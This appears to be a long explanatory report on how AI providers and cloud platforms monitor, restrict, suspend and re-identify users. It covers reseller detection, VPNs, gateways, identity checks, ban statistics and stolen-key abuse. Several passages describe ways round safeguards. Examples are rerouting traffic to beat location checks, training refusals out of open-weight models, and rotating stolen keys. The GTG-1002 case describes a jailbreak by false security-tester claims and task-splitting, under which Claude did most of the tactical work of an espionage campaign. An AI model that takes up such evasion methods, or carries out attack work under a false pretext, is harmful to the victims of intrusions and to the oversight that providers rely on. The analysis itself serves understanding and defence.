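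The published code sent three facts about the user's settings. It did not give Anthropic a hidden way into the computer, which is what "backdoor" normally means. Anthropic replied only about users in China, but the check could also run for a European engineer who visited Shanghai and connected through an employer's gateway.

Anthropic promised to remove the marker in its release of July 2, two days after Shihipar's statement.

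### Whether the secrecy was worth it

There is a reasonable case for hiding a check like this. If Anthropic had announced it, resellers would have defeated it the same day. The check collected very little, stayed inactive for most people and targeted customers who were breaking Anthropic's rules. Once Anthropic had connected an account to a reseller's address, it could also keep watching that account after the marker was gone.

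Thereallo accepts that detecting resellers is a legitimate aim and doesn't call the feature malicious, but argues that Anthropic should have used a documented telemetry field. Thereallo thinks the hidden version mostly singled out ordinary developers with unusual setups, because a serious adversary could easily get round it. That criticism is correct for the period after June 30, but it probably underrates the marker while it was secret, because resellers had no reason to evade a check they didn't know about.

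The damage to trust is harder to repair. People let Claude Code read their files and run commands because they believe it does what its documentation describes. Anthropic publishes a careful list of what its telemetry contains and how to turn it off, but for three months the client also sent information that wasn't on the list and that no listed opt-out would stop. Thereallo points out that this makes Anthropic's other privacy promises harder to believe. The undisclosed telemetry also came to light about three weeks after Anthropic apologised for the hidden limits on Fable 5.

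Anthropic could justify the risk to its users' trust by showing that the marker caught many resellers, but according to Malwarebytes, it had not published a detailed account a week after the discovery. Shihipar's explanation further weakens the case for the marker. If the team already had stronger protections, the marker was adding little by June, and Anthropic was risking that trust for an experiment it no longer needed.

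Malwarebytes advises companies to record which version of an AI client they use, review updates before installing them, inspect the client's complete requests in a test environment for odd characters, and avoid depending on a single coding assistant. Few individuals will take these precautions, but one person who finds a hidden check can publish it.

Anthropic would have learned less about resellers from a documented field, because they would have removed it, but the field wouldn't have damaged trust. A provider can better catch people who want to stay hidden by using evidence that doesn't come from the client. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* quotes an Anthropic spokesperson, Michael Aciman, who says the company's detection systems include identity verification. A user can't remove that check by editing the client, although a reseller may be able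 to find someone else to pass it.

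## Proxies, gateways and cloud platforms

A provider can see the network address a request comes from, however the client program identifies itself. Users can change that address by sending requests over a different route. Some routes hide only the user's location, but a company gateway can also hide which employee sent a request. A cloud platform can move the monitoring from the model's maker to another company.

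### What a VPN or proxy hides

A VPN (virtual private network) sends a user's traffic through an encrypted link to the VPN company's server, which forwards it. A proxy also forwards traffic, often for a single program or office. Either way, the AI provider sees the intermediary's IP address instead of the user's. An IP address reveals a connection's rough location and the network it belongs to, so a developer in Lyon who uses a VPN server in Toronto seems to be in Toronto.

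A VPN doesn't change the prompt or the credential sent with it. Trained refusals and real-time classifiers lose no information because they work on the text. Account suspension still works because the provider rejects a suspended credential whatever IP address it comes from.

A VPN weakens cross-request monitoring because it can make accounts with one owner look unrelated. It can also make strangers' accounts look connected, because many of its customers share an IP address. It weakens location checks the most, since the IP address is their most direct evidence of where a user is, though the provider may still have a billing address or phone number.

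A VPN isn't suspicious in itself, since many employers require one for remote work and Anthropic describes Claude Code as "compatible with most popular VPNs and LLM proxies".

A provider can also restrict access to approved network addresses. OpenAI rates its specialised security model, GPT-6 Cyber, as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its risk framework. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, customers must set up a list of permitted network addresses before they use the model. Someone with a stolen key would then also need a way to send requests from one of those addresses.

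### Many people behind one key

If a company's gateway forwards everyone's requests under one key, they all appear to the provider to come from a single customer. Claude Code uses the gateway's credential even if the developer is also signed in to a personal account, according to Anthropic's *Connect Claude Code to an LLM gateway*.

Unlike a VPN, a gateway can read and change the prompt, for example to remove passwords. The provider's classifier still checks whatever text reaches the model, so a company that runs a gateway can add its own filter but can't remove the provider's.

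A gateway log can also miss some traffic, because Claude Code's web and Slack versions always use Anthropic's API directly. Anthropic advises companies that need all traffic to go through the gateway not to enable those versions.

Because the key is shared, one person's misuse can affect everyone's access. If an organisation's suspicious cybersecurity activity passes a threshold and its requests don't identify individual users, OpenAI may temporarily cut off the whole organisation from the affected models. At a firm with 200 developers, one employee's malware project could block the other 199 from those models, as could a penetration test that OpenAI's systems wrongly flag.

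### Identifiers for individual users

To avoid this, a customer can attach a code for the individual user to each request. OpenAI calls the code a "safety_identifier", and Anthropic has a similar field called "user_id". The customer usually hashes the user's username or email address, which gives the same code every time without revealing the name. The provider can then count flags for each code, and only the customer can easily look up whose it is.

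Neither company generally requires these codes. OpenAI recommends them for products where individual people interact with a model. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* leaves the choice to the customer but notes that the codes help Anthropic locate violations more precisely.

The benefit is clearest in OpenAI's rules. Under its cybersecurity rules, OpenAI may suspend only the affected user, after human review and warnings, if the customer sends a different code for each person. OpenAI also uses the codes to enforce its rules on biology and chemistry. It may first delay replies to a suspected user while it runs extra checks, and if it is highly confident of a violation, it blocks that code from its models completely. OpenAI says it can't currently unblock an individual code, so a person blocked by mistake could stay blocked.

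Zero data retention (ZDR) doesn't prevent action against individual users. OpenAI may still limit a ZDR customer's access at the user or organisation level, and it also blocks individual requests that look suspicious.

The codes are reliable only if the customer assigns them honestly. A dishonest customer could hide one person by giving them a new code for every request, which would spread that person's flags over many apparent users. This wouldn't easily protect the customer's own account, though, because the requests would still come from the same organisation, and OpenAI warns that the whole organisation can lose access after repeated violations.

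Honest customers can also lose track of people. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, the guide to a commercial gateway that connects programs to many providers, suggests using a session ID for visitors who haven't signed in. That ID normally changes when the visitor starts a new session. OpenAI asks customers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, which is hard on a website that doesn't require an account.

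Vercel's gateway passes the code on in whichever field the provider expects, even if the request goes through a cloud platform. So whether a gateway hides individual users depends on how the company sets it up.

Anthropic has a more detailed option for businesses that serve other businesses. According to Anthropic's *User Profiles*, a platform can register each of its end customers, including companies it resells access to, and identify the relevant customer in each request. A profile can include a country, an account status and a hashed email address, but Anthropic doesn't verify these details. The platform can also send end customers a link to Anthropic's verification portal, which lets Anthropic check some of them itself.

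A company with many users has good reason to send the codes, because they reveal little and without them each user's access depends partly on how all the others behave.

### Who polices a cloud platform

Many companies get Claude from Amazon, Google or Microsoft because they already have contracts, security controls and billing there. Anthropic's policies for Covered Models apply on all three platforms, and so do the model's real-time classifiers. Who stores records, reviews them and deals with the customer depends on the platform.

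The table shows the arrangements for the Fable models in late 2026, for customers without a ZDR exemption.

| | Amazon Bedrock | Google Cloud | Microsoft Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the records | AWS | Google | Anthropic |
| Who analyses them automatically | AWS | Google and the model's maker | Anthropic |
| Whose staff may read flagged text | AWS's | Google's | Anthropic's |
| Who can cut off a customer | AWS | Google | Anthropic, as operator; Microsoft controls the Azure subscription |

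On Bedrock, AWS keeps all Fable traffic for up to 30 days and checks it with automated classifiers, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. AWS staff may read the traffic that the classifiers flag. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only flagged traffic, so the difference between the two model makers' storage policies carries over to Bedrock.

If AWS suspects a violation, it emails the address on the customer's account to ask how the customer is using the service. If the customer has broken the rules or doesn't answer, AWS may suspend access to one model or to all of Bedrock. A company whose AWS account is registered to a former employee's email address could therefore lose access without breaking the rules.

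Google may suspend or end a customer's access to its AI platform or to Google Cloud services, which may also host the customer's website and databases. Before a project can use Fable, someone authorized to bind the company must accept a special safety addendum. The addendum also covers recent Opus and Sonnet models if the customer uses them with the lighter safeguards of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program.

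Microsoft Foundry is different because Anthropic runs the Claude service there itself. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, customers can run some Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models on Azure's infrastructure, but Fable and Mythos run only on Anthropic's. Foundry lacks the server-side handover to a weaker model, so developers have to build it into their own programs.

When a model runs on Azure's infrastructure and Anthropic's systems flag text for review, Anthropic stores the text on Azure and keeps classifier scores and identifiers on its own systems. In July, InfoQ (2026) reported that, according to Microsoft's documentation, flagged text could leave Azure for review by Anthropic. Anthropic's newer description clarifies where the text is stored, but it doesn't help a company that objects to Anthropic's staff reading it. InfoQ also quoted a practitioner whose client, a big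 Dutch bank, didn't allow the use of Anthropic's models through Foundry.

For OpenAI's models on Azure, Microsoft instead does the monitoring and decides on suspensions. A company that uses both kinds of model may therefore have to satisfy two sets of reviewers, even if it gets a single Azure bill.

Someone who uses several platforms is harder to detect because the records are divided among companies. AWS has the Bedrock records, Google has those from its own platform, and Anthropic has those from Foundry and its direct customers. Unless the companies compare what they find, they may not notice that three modest sets of flags are alarming when combined.

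### Whether Bedrock's records leave AWS

Accounts conflict on whether Anthropic receives the text that Bedrock stores, mainly because AWS changed its terms. When Fable 5 launched on June 9, customers had to turn on a setting named "provider_data_share". AWS told them their data would then "leave AWS's data and security boundary". The model allowed no other setting, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026).

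In early September, with the release of Fable 5.1, AWS (2026) announced a new setting, "aws_review", under which Amazon staff do the human review. The old setting still works, but according to AWS's *Data retention*, it no longer makes AWS share anything with the model's maker. Under both settings, AWS keeps the prompts and replies within its own boundary for up to 30 days.

The retained data therefore stays inside AWS now. What happened between June and September is less clear. AWS says only that it doesn't share content with model makers "today". In its explanation of the policy that took effect on June 9, Anthropic says that data retained through Bedrock stays in AWS. This contradicts the launch announcement, but Anthropic may have updated its explanation later.

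If a customer lets AWS process requests in other regions, AWS stores the records where the processing happens, so the data may still leave the customer's region. Amazon also sells a separate service, Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates. Anthropic handles the data retained there as it does for its direct customers, so a buyer has to know which of the two similarly named services it has.

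If a Bedrock customer selects zero retention, AWS blocks requests to Fable, and an employer can lock that setting for the whole organisation. Allowing review for Fable doesn't cause AWS to store traffic to models that don't need it, such as Opus 4.8. Customers eligible for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards have zero retention on Bedrock until December 31, 2026, after which AWS will retain all their traffic to these models for up to 30 days.

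Google's documents leave a similar conflict unresolved. Google says customers must let it share their data with Anthropic to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5, while Anthropic says the retained data stays in Google Cloud. Both could be true if Anthropic's software analyses the records inside Google's systems. Google's sentence about sharing could also be left over from the launch, since it doesn't mention the newer versions. A bank or hospital should get a written answer from Google before relying on either statement.

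### Why Anthropic also checks ownership

Anthropic serves only certain countries, and China isn't one of them. A location check can block someone who connects from Shanghai without hiding their location. A VPN gets past the check by giving a false location, but a company can also pass it without one by connecting from a country Anthropic serves.

Suppose a technology group in Shanghai owns a subsidiary in Singapore with a real office, local staff and a Singapore bank account. The subsidiary sends its requests from Singapore without a VPN, so better VPN detection wouldn't stop them. The parent could still benefit from the subsidiary's work with Claude.

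In September 2025 Anthropic extended its restrictions to companies controlled by owners in unsupported countries, wherever the companies operate. This includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those countries. Anthropic argued that the law in such countries can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that subsidiaries could use Claude to help their parent companies develop competing AI.

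The rule works where location checks fail because rerouting traffic doesn't change who owns a company. The Singapore subsidiary fails the test whatever address it connects from, even if the Shanghai group holds its shares through another company in a third country.

Ownership is harder to check than an address. It doesn't appear in the request, so the provider needs company registers, corporate documents or an investigation, and an owner can stay hidden by having other people hold the shares. On Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud company deals directly with the customer and is probably better placed to check. If a platform resells Claude, the country in an end customer's profile may be only what the platform has told Anthropic.

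The rule also excludes some harmless customers. For example, it bars a London design studio with a Chinese majority owner even if the staff would use Claude only to write brochures. Anthropic accepts this because it can't know what a parent company might later demand.

An ownership test doesn't help with individuals. Anthropic can check their identity, but a photo ID doesn't prove where they are or whom they work for.

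### Leaving for another model

A user can escape all of a provider's server-side controls by sending the request elsewhere. This is easy because many programs work with models from several companies. An example in Vercel's guide uses Anthropic's software library to send a question to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The client therefore doesn't determine whose safeguards apply.

A user who switches to another provider's hosted model becomes subject to that provider's classifiers, records and power to close accounts. Those controls may be just as strict, but the new provider starts without the first one's history of the user, so OpenAI doesn't automatically know if Anthropic has suspended someone.

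Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware has no provider to score prompts, keep records or close an account. The developer also cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, whereas Anthropic was able to take Fable 5 offline in June. But the largest open-weight models need expensive servers, so many people rent access from a hosting company, which can keep logs and cut them off.

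When a model runs on private hardware, the only safeguards left are those in its weights. A trained refusal is fairly weak protection, because the user can train it away and the model still has the dangerous knowledge. A developer can instead leave some of that knowledge out of the training data, as the Chinese company Moonshot did with material about cyberattacks for its model Kimi K3.1 Pro.

This safeguard works on any computer and doesn't depend on knowing who the user is. But much of hacking is ordinary programming and careful reasoning, which a developer can't remove without making the model worse at other tasks. Defenders and attackers both go without the missing knowledge, and Moonshot can't restore it for a verified security team by changing a permission, as Anthropic can with Mythos. Someone with suitable attack material could train some of the skill back in, though this should take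 more data and effort than removing a refusal.

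## How accounts are flagged, suspended and restored

A suspension works regardless of the customer's client program or network route, but it stops only one account. The provider must first decide who deserves to be suspended, often with little evidence.

### From a flag to a closed account

Enforcement usually starts with an automated flag. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes flags from classifiers and from software that compares uploaded images with known child abuse images. A flag doesn't prove wrongdoing. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* states that running into a block is not in itself a violation, so a toxicologist whose question about poisons triggers a classifier hasn't broken a rule.

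Software or an employee may then review the flag, using whatever text is still stored under the retention terms. If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the user, or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access. For API customers, warnings depend on the amount of violating behaviour across the whole API account, according to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. A company can therefore get a warning even if each developer is responsible for only a little of that behaviour.

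OpenAI can issue a warning, which leaves the account working, impose a temporary safety suspension, or close the account permanently. It also restricts some accounts without accusing the owner of wrongdoing, for example when an intruder seems to have logged in. Users who don't finish a required identity or age check can lose access too. In Italy, OpenAI gives customers 60 days to complete the age check and then disables the account until they do.

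Neither company promises to take these steps in order. OpenAI sends warnings for some violations, and Anthropic can go straight to termination. An older version of Anthropic's policy let it act if it "learned" of a violation, but it now needs only to suspect one. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, notes in *Anthropic API Usage Policy* that the latest revision also added warnings and limits as milder penalties.

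Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) allow the company to report a user's prompts and replies to law enforcement at its sole discretion. It routinely reports child abuse material, and its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the American clearinghouse for such material, in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from matches with known images. In the misuse cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, it banned the accounts and shared intelligence with authorities "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

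### Notice and appeal

Consumers' rights depend on their provider and where they live. The table draws on the American and European versions of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service*, on OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* and on OpenAI's general rules.

| Provider and customer | When it may cut off access | Notice | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, American terms | It believes the user has breached the terms | None required | Form, after logging in |
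| Anthropic, European terms | It believes the user has materially breached the terms, or security requires immediate action | None required in these cases; 30 days if it ends a subscription for another reason | Form, after logging in |
| OpenAI, general rules | It reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or others | Usually an email with the reason | Link in the email, or a web form |
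| OpenAI, European terms | It finds a breach or a risk of harm, "acting reasonably and objectively" | Reasonable efforts to warn before termination, with exceptions | Through customer support |

European customers get somewhat more protection, though both companies can still act at once in serious cases. Anthropic gives no refund if it closes a subscription for a breach, though in Europe the breach must be material.

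Google has the most far-reaching penalty for consumers. According to ConductAtlas, it may suspend a person's whole Google Account in severe or repeated cases, including their email and stored photos. Microsoft comes closest to offering a hearing, because it usually lets Azure customers respond to a finding of abuse before it penalizes them.

The notice period in Anthropic's business terms protects a customer's contract more than its access. Anthropic must normally give 30 days' notice to end the contract, and a customer in material breach can use that time to fix the breach, according to the terms ConductAtlas reproduces. Anthropic can still suspend the service over a violation, and another ConductAtlas excerpt shows that it accepts no liability for the customer's losses. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs, and billing separately*, a post on the developer site DEV, relays a report that the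 firm Belo lost more than 60 Claude accounts at once.

If Anthropic bans a consumer's account, the consumer can still log in to appeal, export their data or delete the account, although Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation. If Anthropic has paused an organisation but not a member's own account, the member can request a review on the organisation's behalf.

An appeal is hard to write if the provider doesn't identify the offence. In *API Organization Deactivated Without Prior Warning*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer in Kazakhstan describes losing access on March 30, 2026. The developer says OpenAI rejected the appeal within a day, named no violation and ruled out further appeals. The post gives only the developer's side and may omit something. But a reply in another thread there, *Account Deactivated*, acknowledges that a known issue had closed some accounts by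 mistake.

Vague notices make it harder for attackers to adapt, as hidden safeguards do, but innocent users can't explain a conversation if they don't know which one was flagged. Naming the type of violation and the approximate date would help those users a lot, and would mostly reveal what most attackers could already guess.

European law may eventually require AI providers to explain account bans more fully. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to have an accessible complaints system and to allow outside dispute resolution, as ConductAtlas notes. However, Anthropic considers only some features of Claude.ai to be covered by the act, so a user banned over an ordinary chat may not benefit.

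### Why a flag can justify a block but not a ban

Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, and that a classifier catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. These numbers are illustrative. The classifier flags 95 harmful requests and about 1,000 harmless ones, so the share of flags that are right is:

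95 / (95 + 1,000) ≈ 8.7%

The 0.1% error rate is the share of harmless requests that are wrongly flagged, not the share of flagged people who are wrongly flagged. Because there were 9,999 harmless requests for every harmful one, more than nine in ten flags are wrong.

Blocking all the flagged requests is still reasonable. It stops 95 of the 100 harmful requests, and the roughly 1,000 honest users who lose an answer, or get one from a weaker model, can carry on working. If the provider banned every flagged user instead, and each request came from a different account, it would close about 1,000 honest accounts to remove 95 harmful ones.

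Reviewing flags before banning users makes the bans much more accurate. If a reviewer confirms 90% of the correct flags and 2% of the false ones, the provider bans about 86 users rightly and 20 wrongly, so 81% of its bans are right. That may be good enough for temporary suspensions, but an error rate of almost one in five is high for permanent closures.

The provider can also look at evidence other than the prompt. If it applies the same classifier to a group of accounts in which one request in 100 is harmful, such as accounts opened in bulk, about 91% of the flags are right. Repeated flags on one account help for a similar reason, unless they all come from the same misunderstanding. A penetration tester working on one authorised project can set off a classifier 50 times, and the later flags add almost no evidence to the first.

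Relying on group evidence disadvantages honest people who resemble the group. A traveller who shares a VPN address with a hundred spam accounts sets off the classifier no more often than other honest users, but the provider is more likely to believe the flag.

### How many accounts Anthropic bans

Anthropic publishes totals every six months. The figures here cover late 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), early 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and late 2025 (Anthropic). The last column is calculated from the others.

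| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Reversed bans | Reversals per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11 |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and Anthropic doesn't explain why. Claude gained users, but the total also includes accounts banned for breaking the rules on supported countries. A crackdown on bulk registrations could add millions of bans without any change in dangerous use.

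The latest total is about 63,000 bans a day. If one employee could review 100 cases a day, Anthropic would need about 630 reviewers working every day of the week, so software almost certainly makes most of these decisions. This is consistent with the arithmetic on false alarms, because evidence that one script registered 10,000 accounts can be far stronger than a classifier's score for one prompt, and nobody has to read a conversation to use it.

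The rise in successful appeals is more worrying. Anthropic may have made more mistakes or become more willing to admit them, and it's impossible to tell which from the totals. The totals include the mistaken bans during the January dispute over programs that imitated Claude Code, but Anthropic gives no separate count of those.

The 42,000 reversals are roughly a minimum for the number of wrong bans. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, the total would be about 1.2 million. The real number is probably much lower because spammers rarely appeal, but some honest users of free accounts surely didn't appeal either.

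The figures also count accounts, not people. Someone who opens 50 accounts and loses all of them adds 50 to the total, so a high number can mean that bans aren't keeping people out. The figures leave out misuse that Anthropic never noticed and the time between an account's first violation and its closure, a delay that matters most when the user is in the middle of an attack.

### Ten days in September 2025

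Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and considers it to be sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

The operators got past Claude's training by claiming to work for legitimate security firms testing defences. Their software also split each attack into harmless-looking tasks for separate Claude agents. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. The operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as using stolen passwords to move further into a network.

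Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 from its sustained activity. At its peak, the group sent several requests per second, far faster than a person could work. Anthropic doesn't say how long the operation had been running before it was detected.

Over the next ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation and banned accounts as it identified them. It also notified affected organisations where appropriate and worked with the authorities. It published the case in November.

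Ten days is quick for an investigation, but the attack moved much faster. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude took two to six hours to log in to a database with stolen credentials, copy the account details, create a hidden account for later access and sort the results. If Anthropic found an account on the eighth day, the attackers could have used it to do this many times since the first alarm.

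Banning accounts one by one also risked warning the attackers that Anthropic had found them. Waiting to close every account together might have revealed more of the network, but the attackers would have kept harming victims in the meantime. Anthropic was probably right not to wait, because an attacker who can empty a database in an afternoon leaves little time to watch.

The bans cut off the AI labour that had made the attack so fast, at least until the group found a replacement. They couldn't retrieve stolen data or remove the hidden accounts from the victims' systems. Evidence suggests that the group had already handed lasting access to other teams, who might not have needed Claude. The attackers also kept their own control software, which ran mostly standard open-source tools, and Claude's detailed notes on each intrusion. They could use these to resume work under a new account or with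 another company's model.

Notifying the victims may therefore have achieved more than the bans, because an organisation that knows about an intrusion can change its passwords and look for hidden accounts. Anthropic could also use what it learned to improve its cyber classifiers, and it began working on ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

### Recognising a person who comes back

Anthropic forbids banned users from returning through a new account, an existing one or somebody else's, and forbids other users from lending them access. To enforce this, a provider has to connect the new account to the old one. Several kinds of evidence can help it do so, though any of them can lead to a wrong match or a missed one.

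| Evidence | Why it can connect two accounts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Payment details | The same card often means the same owner | Families and companies share cards, and one person can have several |
| Phone number | Many people keep a number for years | Phone companies reassign old numbers |
| Email domain | It often identifies an employer or a personal website | It also connects innocent colleagues |
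| Behaviour | People often return to the same project, tools and habits | Strangers who use the same software can look alike |
| Identity document | It names a particular person | The person may be acting for somebody else |

In *Account deactivated after 6 hours*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reports that a second account on the same email domain was gone or locked immediately. This suggests that OpenAI automatically links accounts by email domain. Doing so would help against a spammer who has a private domain, but it would be unfair to the next employee of a small company who signs up.

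Behaviour is the hardest evidence for a returning attacker to change without giving up the work. Zero data retention weakens this evidence more than any other kind, because it leaves few or no old prompts for comparison.

### Who has to show a passport

Identity checks have spread quickly. In 2025, OpenAI began asking organisations for a government ID before they could use some advanced models through its API. Anthropic followed in April 2026 with checks for "certain capabilities", according to TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access 'certain capabilities'*. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* at first covered only individuals, but the current version adds businesses.

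Anthropic then added age and identity checks to its privacy policy for consumer accounts from July 8, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. The change drew attention because the new data includes facial geometry, or measurements computed from a selfie, as The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* explains. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic said the requirement applied to a "small subset of users" whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned. According to the Miami Herald, he described the check as a way to appeal the flag.

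An identity check is better than an immediate ban, and it works well for some suspicions. A passport can show that a user is an adult, or that 40 similar accounts don't all belong to one spammer. But a security researcher flagged for the content of a prompt could hand over a passport and still be under suspicion, because it doesn't show that they had permission to test a hospital's network.

The ID check also can't catch every banned user who returns. Anthropic can match a new document to a banned account only if it had already checked the owner's ID, and it has asked only some users for ID. Anthropic doesn't say whether it makes such comparisons. It lists policy enforcement as one purpose of verification, but it also promises to use the data only to confirm who people are.

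The loss of privacy falls partly on innocent people, because many flags are false. Persona, an outside verification company, collects and holds the ID and selfie. Anthropic doesn't copy the images to its own systems but can view them through Persona's platform, for instance when reviewing an appeal. It says it doesn't train models on them. Keeping the images separate from the chat records limits the damage from a single break-in, but someone who broke into Persona's systems could still steal IDs that are hard to replace and images of faces, which people can't replace at all. Illinois gives facial geometry special legal protection as biometric data.

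Some honest users can't pass Anthropic's identity check, which requires a physical, unexpired government ID with a photo and doesn't accept digital driving licences or temporary paper documents. A user whose passport is away for renewal may have no other accepted ID. People can retry after a blurred photo or ask for help, but someone with no suitable document needs Anthropic's staff to make an exception.

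Verification also makes a mistaken ban harder to escape. Someone known to a provider only by an email address can open another account, even though the rules forbid it, but someone whose ban is attached to their passport may have no way back except an appeal. The more reliably a provider can recognise people, the more it needs to tell banned users what violation it alleges and have someone reconsider the evidence when they appeal.

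## Stolen credentials, resellers and networks of accounts

Suspensions and identity checks depend on an account belonging to the person using it, which is not the case when a thief uses a company's API key. The provider's classifiers still check the thief's prompts, and its login check still rejects a suspended key. But the suspension cuts off the company, while the thief switches to another stolen key.

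Resellers and false identities also weaken enforcement. A provider may know which accounts belong to a reseller but not who uses them, and a firm that controls 5,000 accounts under false names loses little when the provider closes one. Working through somebody else's account weakens enforcement more than any other change a user can make.

### What a stolen key is worth

According to Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a criminal who obtains AI credentials can resell them and can use computing that the victim pays for to run attacks. The credentials also conceal the criminal, because the activity appears under the rightful owner's name.

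Stolen credentials damage enforcement most by hiding the thief behind someone else's account. Any flags on the thief's requests count against the account's owner, and the owner's long record of ordinary work can hide a few odd requests.

Most stolen keys come from customers who accidentally exposed them in public code, mobile apps, websites or containers (packaged copies of software that developers share). Criminals search these places constantly. One French-speaking operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and scanned them for passwords and keys. Anthropic says in the cases it investigated, the thieves took keys from customers and never broke into Anthropic's systems.

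Some attackers don't need to steal a key because they can use AI servers that were carelessly configured to accept requests from anyone. Zenity Labs, a security research group, set up decoys of such servers, and between March and May 2026 three operators tried to use them for offensive cyber work. One connected an automated hacking agent and directed it at a real French auction site, but Zenity blocked the attempt. Some of the decoys ran LiteLLM, a common gateway program. If a real company left such a gateway open, the AI provider would see the intruder's requests under the company's key.

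### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

In July 2024, Microsoft discovered that outsiders were using Azure customers' keys to make images that broke its rules. It traced the activity to an international network it named Storm-2139. The network's members had collected keys that customers had exposed, written software that made the keys easy to use, and sold access with instructions for producing forbidden images, including sexual images of celebrities made without their consent.

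Suspending the keys would have cut off the customers who owned them, and the network could have found more keys. Microsoft therefore sued in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024. The court let it seize a website central to the operation, and some members of the network then began to blame each other, including in emails to Microsoft's lawyers. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing to refer the case to prosecutors.

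The lawsuit reached the people misusing the stolen keys, which no account suspension could do. But it took about six months from discovery to seizure and required a legal team that most victims of key theft don't have.

### Attacks that ran on other people's keys

Several of the attackers in Anthropic's September report used stolen keys for their main work. One group belonged to ShinyHunters, a loose collection of criminals who steal companies' data and demand payment not to publish it. The group took AI keys from its victims' software suppliers during break-ins, and used one for about three weeks to break into a French retail chain and continue an attack on a non-profit organisation.

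A French-speaking hacktivist, someone who hacks for political reasons, ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys in spring 2026. The targets were European political parties, media, think tanks and their software suppliers. The hacktivist tracked 42 organisations and broke into at least 14, taking about 140,000 records from one campaign platform alone. Some of those records listed people's political opinions. The hacktivist then published a service that let anyone search by name for people linked to the targeted movement.

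That campaign's software switched between keys so that its requests blended in with those of the keys' owners. Splitting work across accounts also makes it harder to connect the flags raised on each one.

Anthropic doesn't say when the owners noticed, or whether its own systems had flagged the keys earlier. Both periods are long compared with the attacks. In one ShinyHunters case, the attackers went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours, so a provider that took a day to shut down a stolen key would have acted too late to protect that company.

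A third actor, a Russian-speaking criminal group that had previously attacked hotel-booking firms, tricked an AI company's automated testing system into revealing its stored keys to accounts with several AI providers. The group immediately began using these in its attacks instead of its own keys. It then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days with similar methods.

The group tried more than a dozen ways to access a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and all failed. Anthropic doesn't explain each failure, but a stolen key only gives access to the models its owner can use. Restricting who can use a model therefore still helps when keys are stolen, provided that the few organisations with access protect theirs well. The group evidently understood this, since it was looking for companies that might have access.

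### A project setting that could expose a key

A user can also lose a key through a setting that somebody else wrote. Claude Code reads some of its settings from a file in the project folder, which lets a team share one setup. One of these settings is the address Claude Code sends its requests to, which companies change to use a gateway.

The security firm Check Point found that an attacker could steal a developer's API key by publishing a useful-looking project whose settings file contained the attacker's own address (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026, *Caught in the Hook*). If a developer downloaded the project and started Claude Code in its folder, the client sent its first requests to that address, with the full API key attached, before the developer had said whether they trusted the project.

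Files in an Anthropic workspace belong to the workspace rather than to one key, so the theft of a single developer's key could expose the whole team's files. In a test workspace, the researchers used one key to read files that the service would not normally let users download. A thief could also have deleted files, added malicious ones or used up the team's credit.

Donenfeld and Vanunu reported the flaw on October 28, 2025, and Anthropic fixed it two months later, before the details became public. Claude Code now sends nothing until the user agrees to trust the project. So the protection depends on developers deciding carefully whether to trust a project, and many people treat a settings file as harmless.

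In this case, the change of setting harms the user but doesn't disable the provider's safeguards. If the thief had used the key to write malware, the classifier would have blocked what it recognised, and the flags would have gone on the developer's record.

### Resellers

Resellers buy or steal access to a model and sell it on, usually at a discount or to people in countries the provider doesn't serve. Dozens of unrelated people may use the model through one reseller account. In one of Anthropic's cases, a single account exchanged tens of thousands of messages in a few days for more than a dozen customers. One customer used it for about an hour to write a grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. Closing the account cut off all the customers but didn't reveal who any of them were.

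Buyers of resold access also take risks. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that Anthropic calls GTG-50021 advertised cheap access to Claude, then secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. The group also used its software to steal customers' real Anthropic logins, which it sold to other resellers. A customer's own account could then be suspended because a stranger misused it.

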